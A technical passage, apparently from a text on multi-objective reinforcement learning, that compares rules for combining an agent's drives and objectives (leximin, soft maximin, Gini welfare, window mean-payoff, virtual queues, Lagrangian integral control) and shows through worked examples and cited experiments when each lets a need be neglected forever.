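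### Needs that no service can satisfy

Suppose a broken sensor reports a drive of 20, and nothing the robot does can lower it. No schedule can then meet a limit of 5, so the limit rule can't help the robot choose how to serve its other needs. Under the minimax rule, all schedules that keep the other drives at or below 20 are equally good. A robot that always serves the highest drive spends every step on the faulty reading until another drive exceeds 20. It permanently neglects any need whose drive saturates below 20.

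A faulty reading that keeps rising is worse. If it rises by 1 per step, it stays above every drive that rises more slowly, and the robot abandons those needs even though their drives accumulate. The earlier argument against abandonment doesn't apply, because it assumed that serving a need returns its drive to 0.

If the faulty reading rises by only 0.1 per step and a working need's drive grows by 0.9, the robot serves the working need at longer and longer intervals. After t steps the reading is 0.1t, and the working need's drive must exceed that before the robot serves it. If the robot serves it at step 800, its drive doesn't catch up until step 900, and the next wait is about 112 steps. Each wait is about an eighth longer than the one before.

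*Leximin*, a rule from welfare economics, is the usual reply to this problem. It compares the highest drives first and moves to the next highest whenever there is a tie. With one drive stuck at 20, an outcome with drives of 20, 3 and 1 beats one with 20, 15 and 0, because 3 is less than 15. The robot therefore has a reason to look after its other needs.

Leximin can also break the tie between schedules for the fast and slow needs. The fast drive peaks at 1.8 under each schedule, while the slow drive peaks at 0.2 if the robot alternates, 1.0 if it serves the slow need every ten steps, and 1.8 if it does so every 18 steps. Leximin therefore selects alternation, even though the fast drive then reaches 1.8 every second step rather than every tenth, because it compares only the peaks and not how often they occur.

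The reply works only if effort can't lower the stuck drive at all. Suppose constant effort can lower it from 20 to 19.9. Leximin then ranks drives of 19.9 and 15 above drives of 20 and 2, so the robot lets its second drive rise from 2 to 15 in order to lower the first by 0.1. The robot can therefore still put all its effort into a need that barely responds.

Leximin doesn't help with saturated drives either. In the example with the fast-draining battery, permanently abandoning the joints gives peaks of 5 for the battery and 4 for the joints, while servicing the joints once raises the battery's peak to 10. Leximin compares 5 with 10 and selects abandonment without comparing the joints' peaks.

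Applying leximin to every drive at every step, rather than to each drive's peak, takes account of time but can still allow permanent neglect. The robot with a joint drive of 1 and a trip that would produce a drive of 10 would still never get its oil, because leximin treats a single 10 as worse than any number of 1s. The rule also can't distinguish between some endless histories. If one robot's joint drive is 4 at every step and another's alternates between 4 and 0, both sorted lists begin with infinitely many 4s, so the comparison never reaches the zeros.

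## Combining drives before or after combining time steps

Most of the rules so far combine an agent's drives at each step and then combine the steps. A designer can instead average each drive over time and then weigh the averages against each other. The order can determine whether a rule allows a need to be neglected forever.

Both orders give the same result if the rule for combining drives is a weighted sum, because numbers add up to the same total in any order. With a non-linear rule, such as squaring the drives or taking the highest one, the order matters. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two objectives and a target of 3 for each. The agent earns 0 and 3 at one step, then 3 and 0 at the next. The rule measures how far the agent is from its targets and depends mostly on the larger miss. Applying the rule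 to the totals gives a perfect score of 0, because both totals are 3. Applying it at each step and then adding the results gives −3.03, because one objective is 3 short each time.

### Steady neglect against taking turns

Suppose a robot has two needs, A and B, and can follow one of two policies. Under policy N, it never serves B, so the drive for A is 0 and the drive for B is 1.5 at every step. Under policy S, it serves the needs in turn, so the drive for A is 2 and the drive for B is 0 at one step, and these values swap at the next.

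| Rule | Policy N | Policy S | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the drives at each step, then average | 1.5 | 2 | N |
| Take the highest drive at each step, then average | 1.5 | 2 | N |
| Take the highest drive ever reached | 1.5 | 2 | N |
| Add the squared drives at each step, then average | 2.25 | 4 | N |
| Average each drive, then add the squares | 2.25 | 2 | S |
| Average each drive, then take the highest | 1.5 | 1 | S |

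Changing the formula for combining drives at each step would not help. At every step, both policies have one need at 0, while the other is at 1.5 under N and 2 under S. Any rule that treats both needs alike and counts a larger drive as worse will therefore rate every step of S below every step of N. To make such a rule favour B, the designer has to build the history of neglect into the drive itself, for example by letting the drive accumulate.

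Averaging each drive first protects B from permanent neglect here, but it does not limit how long the turns last. If A and B take turns being neglected for 1,000 steps each, the averages are still 1 and 1. If each turn is twice as long as the one before, each need's running average eventually swings between about 0.67 and 1.33. Even the higher figure is below 1.5, so the rule still ranks this policy above N, although the waits grow without limit.

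Discounting partly limits how long the turns can be. If each turn lasts L steps, the need that is neglected first has a discounted average of 2/(1 + γᴸ). This is below 1.5 only if γᴸ is above 1/3, so turns can last up to 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 109 at γ = 0.99. But the limit applies mainly to early turns, because a very long turn in the distant future hardly changes the discounted total.

### Signed drives that cancel out

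Averaging first can also hide a deviation completely. Suppose a robot is ten degrees too cold for 50 steps and then ten degrees too hot for 50. Its signed temperature drive averages 0, as if the temperature had always been perfect. Taking the magnitude of the drive at each step before averaging gives 10. The order matters for squaring too, since squaring before averaging gives 100 but squaring the average gives 0.

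A surplus can sometimes make up for an earlier shortage. For example, a robot that charges too little in the morning can charge more in the afternoon. The battery's level already reflects both, so there is no reason to let the drive cancel across time steps as well.

Another remedy is to split the signed drive into two drives, one for cold and one for heat. Each then averages 5, so heat and cold no longer cancel. But taking the highest average gives this robot 5, while a robot that is always ten degrees too cold gets 10. Adding the two averages gives 10 for both robots.

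### Three places to apply the rule

If a policy or its environment involves chance, the designer must also decide whether to average over chance outcomes before or after applying the rule. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places to apply a *utility function*, u, which turns several objectives into a single score. In the table, rₜ is the list of rewards at step t, one for each objective, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The formulas omit discounting.

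| Where u applies | Formula | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Each step's rewards | E[Σ u(rₜ)] | Returns of scalarised rewards |
| One run's total | E[u(Σ rₜ)] | Expected scalarised returns |
| The expected total | u(E[Σ rₜ]) | Scalarised expected returns |

Where the function should apply depends on the problem. In a car crash, the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of the impact, and many light bumps don't add up to one hard collision, so the function should apply at each step. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about the result of that course, while a company that processes thousands of videos cares about its average costs and delays.

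A need can have a low expected cost even if some runs neglect it permanently. Suppose a robot with two needs, A and B, flips a coin when it is first switched on. If the coin lands heads, A has a cost of 2 at every step for the robot's whole life, and if it lands tails, B does. Each need's expected average cost is 1, so a rule that takes the higher of the two ranks this robot above one that follows policy N, even though every such robot abandons one of its needs. Applied to the averages from a single run, the same rule gives the coin-flipping robot a cost of 2, which is worse than N's 1.5 and S's 1.

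*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two placements lead to different best policies. In our restatement, an agent earns 1 for each of two objectives at its first step, then chooses among earning another 8 for the first objective, 8 for the second, or 3 for each. The score is the logarithm of the product of the two totals. The balanced option gives totals of 4 and 4, with a product of 16, while either of the other options gives 9 and 1, with a product of 9. The balanced option is therefore best when the score is calculated from each run's totals. But a coin flip between the other two options gives expected totals of 5 and 5, with a product of 25, so the coin flip is best when the score is calculated from the expected totals.

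Applying the rule to one run's total has its own difficulty, because the best action depends on what the agent has already earned. If the first step had earned 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 1, the best second step would be the one that earns 8 for the second objective. Kim and colleagues therefore include the totals so far in the agent's state and reward it at each step for the change in its score. These rewards telescope, as drive-reduction rewards do, but here they add up to the score of the whole run, which the designer wants to maximise. The designer can then use an ordinary learning algorithm without further changes to the rule.

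### Three workers and three toxic tasks

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can involve all three timescales. Their example is exposure to toxic substances, which can harm people through one large dose, a month's accumulated dose, or low doses over years. A company assigns three workers to three tasks each day for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skill levels of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.2. A worker's dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by 1 minus the worker's skill, plus some random noise. The limits are 25 per day and 400 per month. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

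| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

If worker 1 does task 1 every day, the mean dose of 17.5 is well under the daily limit, but it adds up to 525 in a month, which exceeds the monthly limit of 400. Giving task 1 to anyone else breaks the daily limit, so no schedule satisfies both limits.

The company could not meet the monthly limit of 400 even if it were the only limit. The three tasks have a combined toxicity of 105 per day. A worker's dose is the toxicity they handle multiplied by 1 minus their skill, so three workers who each receive exactly 400 a month can handle only about 103 per day between them. The company can do best for its worst-off worker by giving all three about 406 a month.

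The agents could exceed the limits, but doing so lowered their score. For each worker, the utility function gives a score close to 1 for doses well below the limit, exactly 1/2 at the limit, and close to 0 well above it. It then adds the three scores. Mertens and colleagues trained a different algorithm for each placement, and a fourth on the product of all three utilities. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and compared the results over 50 test runs.

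| Where the function applied | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Each day's doses | Keep workers on the tasks that match their skill |
| One month's total | Switch tasks so that all three workers stay near 400, sometimes exceeding the daily limit |
| The expected monthly total | Rotate workers 1 and 2 below the limit and sacrifice worker 3 |
| All three combined | Give worker 3 the most toxic task even more often |

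The shape of the function explains why sacrificing a worker can raise the total score. If worker 3 always does task 1, their monthly dose is 1,680 and their score is almost 0, but the other two score nearly 1 each, for a total of about 1.98. If each worker receives 406, the total is about 1.40. Once worker 3 is far above the limit, further doses barely lower their score, as with a saturating drive.

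Mertens and colleagues suggest that combining the utilities let the agent maximise one or two of them and neglect the rest. They conclude that the employer needs more workers or better protection, and the arithmetic above supports this.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the placements themselves. A month's random noise is small compared with the differences between these schedules, so the published function should also favour sacrificing worker 3 when applied to one month's total, but the agent learned to switch tasks instead. For the combined objective, fixed tasks should score about 10.9 and sacrificing worker 3 about 7.9, yet the agent mostly sacrificed worker 3. The learning algorithms therefore probably account for at least part of the difference between the four schedules. The paper presents the experiments only as an illustration.

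### Soft maximin

A *maximin* rule tries to make the worst-off need as well off as possible and ignores the others. A *soft maximin* rule gives extra weight to needs that are doing badly but still counts the rest. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several such rules. The most successful, called SFELLA, transforms each need's value X and then adds up the results:

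- ln(X + 1) if X is above 0
- 1 − e^(−X) otherwise

A value of 3 becomes about 1.4, while a value of −3 becomes about −19, so the sum depends mostly on the needs that are doing worst. An older rule, MORE, uses −e^(−X) for all values, which treats losses the same way but levels off for large gains.

Smith and colleagues apply these functions to each need's estimated total of future rewards. Applying them to each step's reward instead would give different results. If a need receives 3 at one step and −3 at the next, its undiscounted total is 0, and SFELLA leaves this at 0. Applied at each step, SFELLA gives about 1.4 − 19.1 = −17.7. Transforming each step's reward is more cautious and fairer to individual steps, because a good step cannot offset a bad one before the function magnifies the loss. However, the agent tends to learn more slowly.

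One experiment by Smith and colleagues is close to the robot's problem. An agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile with a gap in between. Each step on the food tile raises its food level by 0.1 and lowers its drink level by 0.09. Each step on the drink tile raises its drink level by 0.02 and lowers its food level by 0.018. The gap lowers both by 0.001. They ran 100 trials of 20,000 steps with γ = 0.9.

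An agent that simply added up the rewards settled on one resource, because moving between the tiles reduced its total reward. With equal weights, a step on the food tile is worth 0.01 and a step on the drink tile only 0.002. Such an agent can maximize its summed reward by eating forever while its drink total falls without limit.

The agents with MORE and SFELLA kept returning to both tiles. To stop either total from falling, an agent has to spend roughly 4.5 to 5.6 times as long drinking as eating, and over the last 5,000 steps both agents spent about 5.3 times as long. The SFELLA agent collected more food than the MORE agent and about as much drink. Smith and colleagues say this is because the MORE agent tries to stay balanced at every moment and so crosses the gap more often, while the SFELLA agent accepts short imbalances and is fairer over time. The evidence for this is modest. The MORE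 agent spent 33.1% of its time in the gap and the SFELLA agent 32.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The difference was significant in a version with an extra tile that provided gold, where the figures were 29.5% and 27.6%.

When each step on the gold tile earned 1.6 gold, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps there, compared with 40 for MORE. Its food and drink totals fell by about 2 per 1,000 steps. Smith and colleagues consider this a small loss in exchange for the gold, but a slow decline that never stops is still neglect if the agent must maintain the need. The discount factor helps explain why SFELLA allowed the decline. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 0.002 per step adds up to only 0.02, which is too small for the exponential to magnify much.

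In another experiment, Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a rule that first meets a safety threshold and only then pursues the main goal, using four small grid worlds and 100 repetitions. During training, SFELLA scored higher in three of the four. In a task of carrying breakable bottles, for example, it scored 6.5 against 1.8. This advantage disappeared when they rounded the values coarsely before applying SFELLA, which suggests that the advantage came from responding to small changes.

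In the fourth world, where the agent had to push a box out of its way, SFELLA scored only about 4 after training, while the threshold rule scored 40. SFELLA also reached 40 when the researchers divided the main reward by 100. A non-linear rule's performance can therefore depend heavily on the units used to measure each objective.

A third rule, called SEBA, squares each deviation from a safety target and subtracts the result. Its input should be the size of the deviation, written as a negative number. The grid worlds supplied the change in the deviation at each step, so improvements appeared as positive numbers, which SEBA squared and subtracted as if they were harm. SEBA did slightly worse than plain addition. A designer who squares drive-reduction rewards would make the same mistake, because squaring gives a fall of 5 in a drive the same penalty as a rise of 5.

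### Max-min learning

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to maximise the lowest of several expected totals. Their example is an agent with three actions: one earns 3 for the first objective, another earns 3 for the second, and the third earns 1 for each. An agent that always takes the same action can earn at most 1 per step for its worse-off objective. If it flips a coin at each step between the two actions that earn 3, it earns an average of 1.5 for each. Roijers and colleagues show that alternating between these two actions also beats always earning 1 for each if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. To treat its needs well under this rule, an agent may therefore have to choose randomly or remember which need it served last.

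Park and colleagues' method searches for a set of weights, one for each objective, and gives more weight to objectives on which the agent is doing badly. In the example, the right weights are 1/2 and 1/2. Both actions then have the same weighted value, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum may still take the first action forever and leave the second objective at 0. Park and colleagues solve this by adding a small bonus for randomness, so that the agent takes both actions equally often.

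Park and colleagues tested the method in a four-room maze that contained one item of the first type, near one exit, and three of the second type, near another. Their agent collected an average of 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second. An agent trained on the average of the two rewards collected 0.76 and 2.56. A third agent, which took the minimum inside each learning update, collected 0.64 and 0.60. They attribute this to slow learning, because the minimum stays at 0 until the agent collects both types.

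They also trained agents to control traffic lights at a crossroads where most cars came from the north and south. Each direction's score was negative and proportional to its waiting time. The worst-off direction scored −1,455 under their method, −1,837 when the minimum was inside the update, and −2,397 when the agent maximised the average.

### Gini welfare

The *generalised Gini welfare function* is a compromise between considering only the worst-off need and averaging over all needs. It sorts the needs from worst-off to best-off and gives each one less weight than the one before. It becomes the max-min rule if all the weight is on the worst-off need, and is close to an ordinary average if the weights are nearly equal. Leximin is the limiting case in which each weight is vastly larger than the next.

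The function, applied to long-run averages, ranks taking turns above steady neglect only if the weight w on the worse-off need is above 2/3. The weighted penalty is 1.5w for policy N and 1 for policy S, whatever w is. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) use weights that halve from one user to the next in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*. For two needs these weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the policies tie. If the penalty for neglecting B were 1.4 per step instead of 1.5, these weights would favor neglecting it forever. If the designer applies the function at each step, N ranks higher whatever the weights are, because its weighted penalty is 1.5w per step and that of S is 2w.

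Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard learning algorithms to this function and tested them on traffic lights, computer networks, and the conservation of two endangered species, one of which eats the other. In the conservation task, the adapted algorithms achieved a lower total population density than the standard ones, but the two species' densities were much more equal, and the scarcer species had a higher density than under the standard algorithms.

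They also prove how much an agent can lose by training with discounting when its designer cares about long-run averages. In simplified form, the loss in welfare is at most

2Rσ(1 − γ)/(γ − (1 − γ)σ)

Here R measures the size of the rewards, and σ roughly measures how long a policy can take to settle into its long-run behaviour. The simplification assumes that σ is the same for the best discounted policy and the policy with the best average. The bound holds only if γ is above σ/(σ + 1), which is about 0.909 when σ = 10. For that σ, the loss is at most 0.22R at γ = 0.99 and 0.02R at γ = 0.999. In the traffic task, one of the adapted algorithms did about equally well with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999.

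This result provides less protection than it may appear to. It assumes the agent can always return to any state that matters in the long run, which excludes the possibility of death. It also covers only long-run averages, which ignore how long each turn lasts.

Siddique and colleagues point out another problem with discounting. Under a discounted Gini rule, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts, so a plan that was best at first may not remain best later. Suppose the robot's only choice at each step is which need takes a loss of 2. At γ = 0.9, it can assign the loss to A now and still plan equal discounted totals by assigning more of the later losses to B. If it makes a new plan at every step and ignores past losses, it can assign the loss to A every time, so B never takes a loss and A is neglected forever.

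Counting past rewards can change which option has the higher welfare. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has already earned 10 for one objective and 0 for the other. It can now earn either 5 for each or 10 for the second objective only. Welfare is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on the lower total and 0.2 on the higher. If only future rewards count, the even split has a welfare of 5 and the other option 2. If past rewards count too, the even split has a welfare of 7, and giving all 10 to the neglected objective has a welfare of 10.

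## Limits on waiting and memories of past neglect

Counting past rewards is one way to make an agent respond to earlier neglect. Another is to limit how long a shortfall may last.

### Making up a shortfall in time

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, strengthen the condition on the long-run average by requiring the agent to make up any shortfall soon. In terms of costs, a *window* opens at every step and closes as soon as the average cost since it opened is at or below a limit the designer sets. A *window mean-payoff objective* limits how long any window can stay open.

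Suppose each step with dry joints counts as 1 for the robot, the limit on the average is 1/2, and a window can last at most 10 steps. If the joints are dry for 5 steps, the robot must keep them oiled for the next 5 to bring the average down to 1/2 by the time the window reaches its maximum length. The joints can therefore never be dry for more than 5 steps in a row.

The objective has four versions. The designer can pick the maximum or require only that some maximum exists. Either requirement can apply from the first step, which Chatterjee and colleagues call the *direct* version, or only from some later step.

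| | Designer picks the maximum | Some maximum exists |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from the first step | Direct fixed window | Direct bounded window |
| Applies from some step on | Fixed window | Bounded window |

The two versions in the bottom row have the same weakness as the long-run average. A robot can leave its joints dry for a million steps and still satisfy both versions if it oils them regularly afterwards.

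All four versions rule out growing gaps, which the average allows. The robot that skipped n steps of oiling from step 2ⁿ had an average deficit of 0. Its tenth bout of neglect has a total deficit of 55, so with a limit of 1/2 the window stays open for 110 steps. The twentieth bout takes 420 steps to make up and the thirtieth takes 930, so the robot eventually exceeds any maximum window length. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, an opponent delays the agent for one step on the first visit to a certain state, two on the second, and so on. The average still meets its threshold, but the shortfalls last longer and longer.

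Requiring bounded windows rarely lowers the achievable average by much. For a single drive, an agent that can achieve an average strictly better than the limit can also keep its windows bounded, though the bound may have to be large. If we shift the scores so that the limit is 0, such an agent with S possible states and whole-number scores between −W and W can keep its windows within (S − 1)(SW + 1) steps. With 20 states and scores between −10 and 10, that is 3,819 steps.

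Windows don't prevent chronic shortfall, because a robot that holds its deficit at exactly 1/2 forever closes every window after one step. A robot that never serves a need also passes if the drive for that need levels off at or below the limit.

### Windows for several needs

When an agent has several needs, each need has its own windows. All the windows must close in time, but they can close at different steps. Chatterjee and colleagues worked out how hard it is to decide whether an agent can meet such requirements whatever its opponent does.

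| Requirement | One drive | Several drives |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | No polynomial-time method known in 2013; the agent needs no memory | coNP-complete in the stricter version; the agent may need infinite memory |
| Windows with a given maximum | Time polynomial in the problem size and the maximum; modest memory | Exponential time; exponential memory |
| Windows with some maximum | At least as hard as the average; no memory | No primitive-recursive method exists |

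With one drive, fixing the maximum wait in advance makes the problem easier to solve than it is under the long-run average. With two or more drives, solving it takes exponential time in the worst case, because the agent has to track how far behind it is on every need at once, and the possible combinations multiply.

Deciding whether any maximum wait exists is far harder than checking a specific one. The method isn't primitive-recursive, and its running time outgrows every fixed stack of exponentials, so no computer could handle the hard cases. A designer dealing with several needs should therefore choose a specific maximum, even a generous one.

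### Windows in random environments

Random failures could make a direct window impossible to keep, just as they could a fixed limit on a drive. If an agent breaks a direct fixed window, it does so within a finite number of steps, and any finite run of bad luck that can happen has a positive probability. An agent can therefore meet this requirement with probability 1 only if it can meet it in every possible outcome. The versions that apply only from some step on are less strict because they allow a finite number of failures.

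Gaba (2026) uses this in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* to combine two standards. The agent must meet a basic standard in every possible outcome and a higher one with probability 1 or as close to 1 as the designer likes.

One of the paper's examples shows why these two probabilities differ. In a version adapted to a robot, the robot must average at least 1 point per step in windows of two steps, and would ideally average 5. It can stay where it is and meet the basic standard forever. It can also attempt a repair that, if it works, lets it meet the higher standard from then on. Each failed attempt takes two steps and breaks the basic standard for that window.

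If the robot keeps trying until the repair works, it succeeds with probability 1. But it is still possible, with probability 0, that every attempt fails, and in that outcome the robot breaks the basic standard forever. If the robot instead gives up after a set number of attempts, it meets the basic standard in every outcome. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, ten attempts give the robot a 99.9% chance of meeting the higher standard as well.

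Gaba proves that deciding whether an agent can meet both standards is no harder, in terms of complexity classes, than deciding whether it can meet one. For windows with a given maximum length, the decision takes polynomial time. But meeting both standards can require much more memory. When the higher standard has to hold only with probability close to 1, the memory can grow in proportion to 1/pⁿ, where p is the smallest probability in the environment and n is the number of states. With p = 0.1 and ten states, this factor is 10 billion. These results are for a single score, so they don't remove the difficulty of tracking several needs.

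### Choosing when to check

A designer can also check for neglect only at certain times. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) study this for decisions that affect several people or groups, and their definitions also apply to several needs. In their example, two countries share 80,000 vaccines over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both plans give each country 40,000 by the end.

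| A's lead over B after month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Equal shares each month | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alamdari and colleagues define four kinds of fairness by when the check takes place:

- *Long-term fairness* considers only the end.
- *Periodic fairness* checks every p steps.
- *Anytime fairness* checks every step.
- *Bounded fairness* checks whenever some condition holds, such as after each million vaccines.

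Despite its name, bounded fairness is therefore unrelated to a bound on waiting. Periodic checks miss any imbalance that evens out between them. Checking every two months would reveal the lead of 40,000, but checking every four months would show no lead.

Frequent checks don't limit waiting by themselves, because the designer still has to combine their results. Averaging the results over an endless run brings back the problems of the long-run average. Taking the worst result comes closer to limiting the wait. The designer can also add up how far each party is above or below the mean at every check. Under the first plan, A is above the mean by 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0, for a total of 40,000, and B is below it by the same total. These totals show that B had to wait, even though the final shares are equal.

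Alamdari and colleagues also prove which measures an agent with finite memory can follow exactly. The measure must take only finitely many values, and a machine with finitely many states must be able to compute its current value from the history. A 20-step limit on waiting meets both conditions, because the robot needs only a counter that stops at 21. The total number of services each need has received does not, because it can grow forever.

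Storing differences instead of totals can keep the numbers small. Alamdari and colleagues tested a memory that subtracts the lowest total from every total, and another that resets every total to zero whenever they are all equal. With totals of 1,005, 1,002 and 1,000, the first memory stores 5, 2 and 0. These numbers stay small as long as the agent treats everyone about equally.

They also propose a learning method called FairQCM. The designer knows how the memory changes after each action, so the method can work out from one real experience what would have happened with other memory contents. The agent learns from these invented experiences as well as the real one. In one test, a shop baked one doughnut per step for five customers who were not always at the counter. In another, a bank lent to two groups while trying to earn a 10% margin. FairQCM gave fairer results than the other learning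 methods in both tests. But each run lasted only 100 steps in the shop and 40 at the bank, so the tests don't show what happens when totals keep growing.

### Full and fading memory

The second repair gives the agent a *remembered deficit*, a running total of how much a need has gone unmet. The agent serves the need once this total exceeds the price. Every past step counts equally under *full memory*, while under *fading memory* the agent multiplies the total by a decay factor below 1 at each step before adding the new deficit. Like Pitis's weights, the remembered deficit makes the agent's behaviour depend on its history.

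Suppose dry joints add 1 at every step and a trip for oil costs 12.

| Steps without oil | 1 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 1 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 50 |
| Fading memory, decay factor 0.9 | 1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

With full memory, the remembered deficit exceeds the threshold for fetching oil at the thirteenth step, and the robot goes. With a decay factor of 0.9, the remembered deficit levels off near 10 even though the need is never met, so it stays below the threshold and the robot never goes.

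If a deficit of x is added at each step and the memory decays by a factor of d, the remembered deficit can't exceed x/(1 − d). With a deficit of 1 per step and a threshold of 12, the robot goes only if d is above 11/12, or about 0.917. It goes at step 39 if d is 0.92, which gives a ceiling of 12.5, at step 18 if d is 0.95, and at step 13 if d is 0.99, the same step as with full memory. A designer who knows the highest possible threshold can therefore choose a decay factor that prevents abandonment, but any fading memory of a bounded deficit fails if the threshold is high enough.

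Comparing the remembered deficit with the downside of going for oil matters as much as remembering it. The robot that counted only the current step incurred its penalty whether or not it went for oil, but here the remembered deficit counts only as a reason to go.

A memory of past neglect can also make the agent serve a need that it would neglect permanently if it only minimised average cost. Suppose a service costs 10 and relieves the need for 5 steps, while neglect costs 1 per step. Minimising average cost then leads to permanent neglect, at a cost of 1 per step. If the agent instead remembers all neglect since the last service, it waits through 11 steps of neglect, serves the need at a cost of 10, and has 5 steps of relief. Its average cost is 21/16, or about 1.31 per step, which is 31% higher than under permanent neglect.

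### Virtual queues

Engineers who manage communication networks use the same idea in a method called *Lyapunov optimisation*. A network has real queues of data waiting to be sent. To enforce a limit that doesn't involve a real queue, such as a limit on average power use, the engineer adds a *virtual queue*, which is a number stored in memory.

Neely (2010), in *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization*, gives the update rule

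Z(t + 1) = max[Z(t) + y(t), 0]

where Z is the length of the virtual queue and y is the amount by which the agent exceeds its limit at step t. When the agent is below the limit, y is negative and the queue shrinks, but never below 0.

The proof that this enforces a long-run limit is short. The queue grows by at least y at every step, so the sum of all the y's up to step t is at most Z(t) − Z(0). Dividing by t gives

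average of y ≤ Z(t)/t − Z(0)/t

If the queue grows more slowly than time, the right-hand side approaches 0, so the long-run average of y is at most 0 and the agent meets its limit. An agent can therefore satisfy a long-run average without predicting the distant future, as long as it tracks the queue in memory and limits its growth.

At each step, the agent picks the action with the lowest value of V × penalty + Z × y, where V is a positive number that the designer chooses. The neglected limit counts for more as its queue, Z, gets longer, while a higher V puts more weight on the penalty. Neely proves that if some policy can meet all the limits with a little to spare, the average penalty comes within B/V of the lowest possible, where B is a constant. Raising V also lengthens the average queue, which can grow in proportion to V.

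Suppose the robot can keep its joints oiled for one step at a penalty of 2, and the designer wants them dry for at most a quarter of steps. Each dry step then adds 0.75 to the queue Z, and each oiled step removes 0.25. The robot oils its joints whenever Z is above 2V. With V = 1, it leaves them dry for three steps, oils them for one, and then repeats a cycle of one dry step and three oiled ones. With V = 100, it leaves them dry for 267 steps before settling into the same cycle.

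Both robots meet the limit exactly and pay a long-run average of 1.5 per step, so the higher V has no benefit here. A higher V helps when prices vary, because the robot can then wait until the price is low.

*Energy-Aware Wireless Scheduling with Near Optimal Backlog and Convergence Time Tradeoffs* (2014) describes the simplest case, in which a transmitter with one queue sends data only when queue length times channel quality reaches a threshold, V.

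### A queue that limits the wait

An ordinary virtual queue enforces only an average, so gaps can still grow. The proof above holds even for a queue that grows without limit, as the square root of time. A small request can also get stuck. If one unit of work is waiting and the penalty for doing it is 10, a queue length of 1 may never outweigh the penalty.

Neely, Saber Tehrani and Dimakis (2010), in *Efficient Algorithms for Renewable Energy Allocation to Delay Tolerant Consumers*, limit waiting by adding a second, virtual queue that tracks it. In their model, a wind or solar supplier has customers who accept some delay. The supplier can serve them for free when there is enough wind or sun, or buy energy elsewhere at a price that changes over time. The real queue, Q, holds the unmet requests. The virtual queue, Z, grows by a fixed amount ε at every step while any request is waiting, and shrinks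 by the amount of energy supplied. The supplier buys energy when Q + Z exceeds a constant V times the current price.

For a single request of 1 unit, with V = 1, ε = 1 and a constant price of 10, Q stays at 1 while Z rises to 10. After ten steps without wind or sun, their sum is 11 and the supplier buys the energy. In general, no request waits longer than

(2V × highest price + largest arrival + ε)/ε

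steps, rounded up. If the highest price is 10 and at most 1 unit arrives per step, the longest possible wait is 22 steps for ε = 1 and 211 steps for ε = 0.1. For ε = 0 the formula gives no limit.

This guarantee combines the two repairs, because a memory of waiting produces an explicit limit on the wait. It requires a known highest price and a supplier that can always buy enough energy. Neely and colleagues also tested the method on six months of data from the Californian electricity market, where it cost substantially less than a simple greedy method.

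### Integral control

Control engineers call a response to the accumulated error *integral control*. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that a standard method for training safe agents works this way. The method multiplies each safety cost by a number λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and subtracts the result from the reward. After each round of training, λ rises if the agent exceeded its cost limit and falls if the agent stayed below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. The update rule for λ has the same form as a virtual queue's, apart from a scaling factor, but λ usually changes between rounds of training rather than while the agent is working.

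An accumulated error can overshoot. If an agent exceeds its limit by 2 in each of ten rounds, λ may rise by 20, and it falls again only while the agent stays below the limit. The agent first becomes too cautious, then relaxes and breaks the limit again. Stooke and colleagues observed these swings throughout training and reduced them by adding two terms to λ, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to how fast the violation is changing. This gave better control of violations in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments.

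The proportional term could not replace the integral, which sums past deficits. Suppose a robot's urgency is four times its current deficit, and service requires an urgency above 12. A steady deficit of 3 gives an urgency of exactly 12, so the deficit persists. If the urgency also includes the sum of past deficits, it exceeds 12 at the next step.

Some designers let the integral fade. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) does this because the full sum usually rises too quickly when the limit is tight and the agent starts out unsafe. Its method moves the stored value part of the way towards the current violation at each update, so a constant violation of 1 brings the stored value close to 1 and no further. This avoids an excessive reaction to a bad start, but it also puts a ceiling on the stored value again, so the agent may tolerate a violation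 forever.

### The cake and the donut

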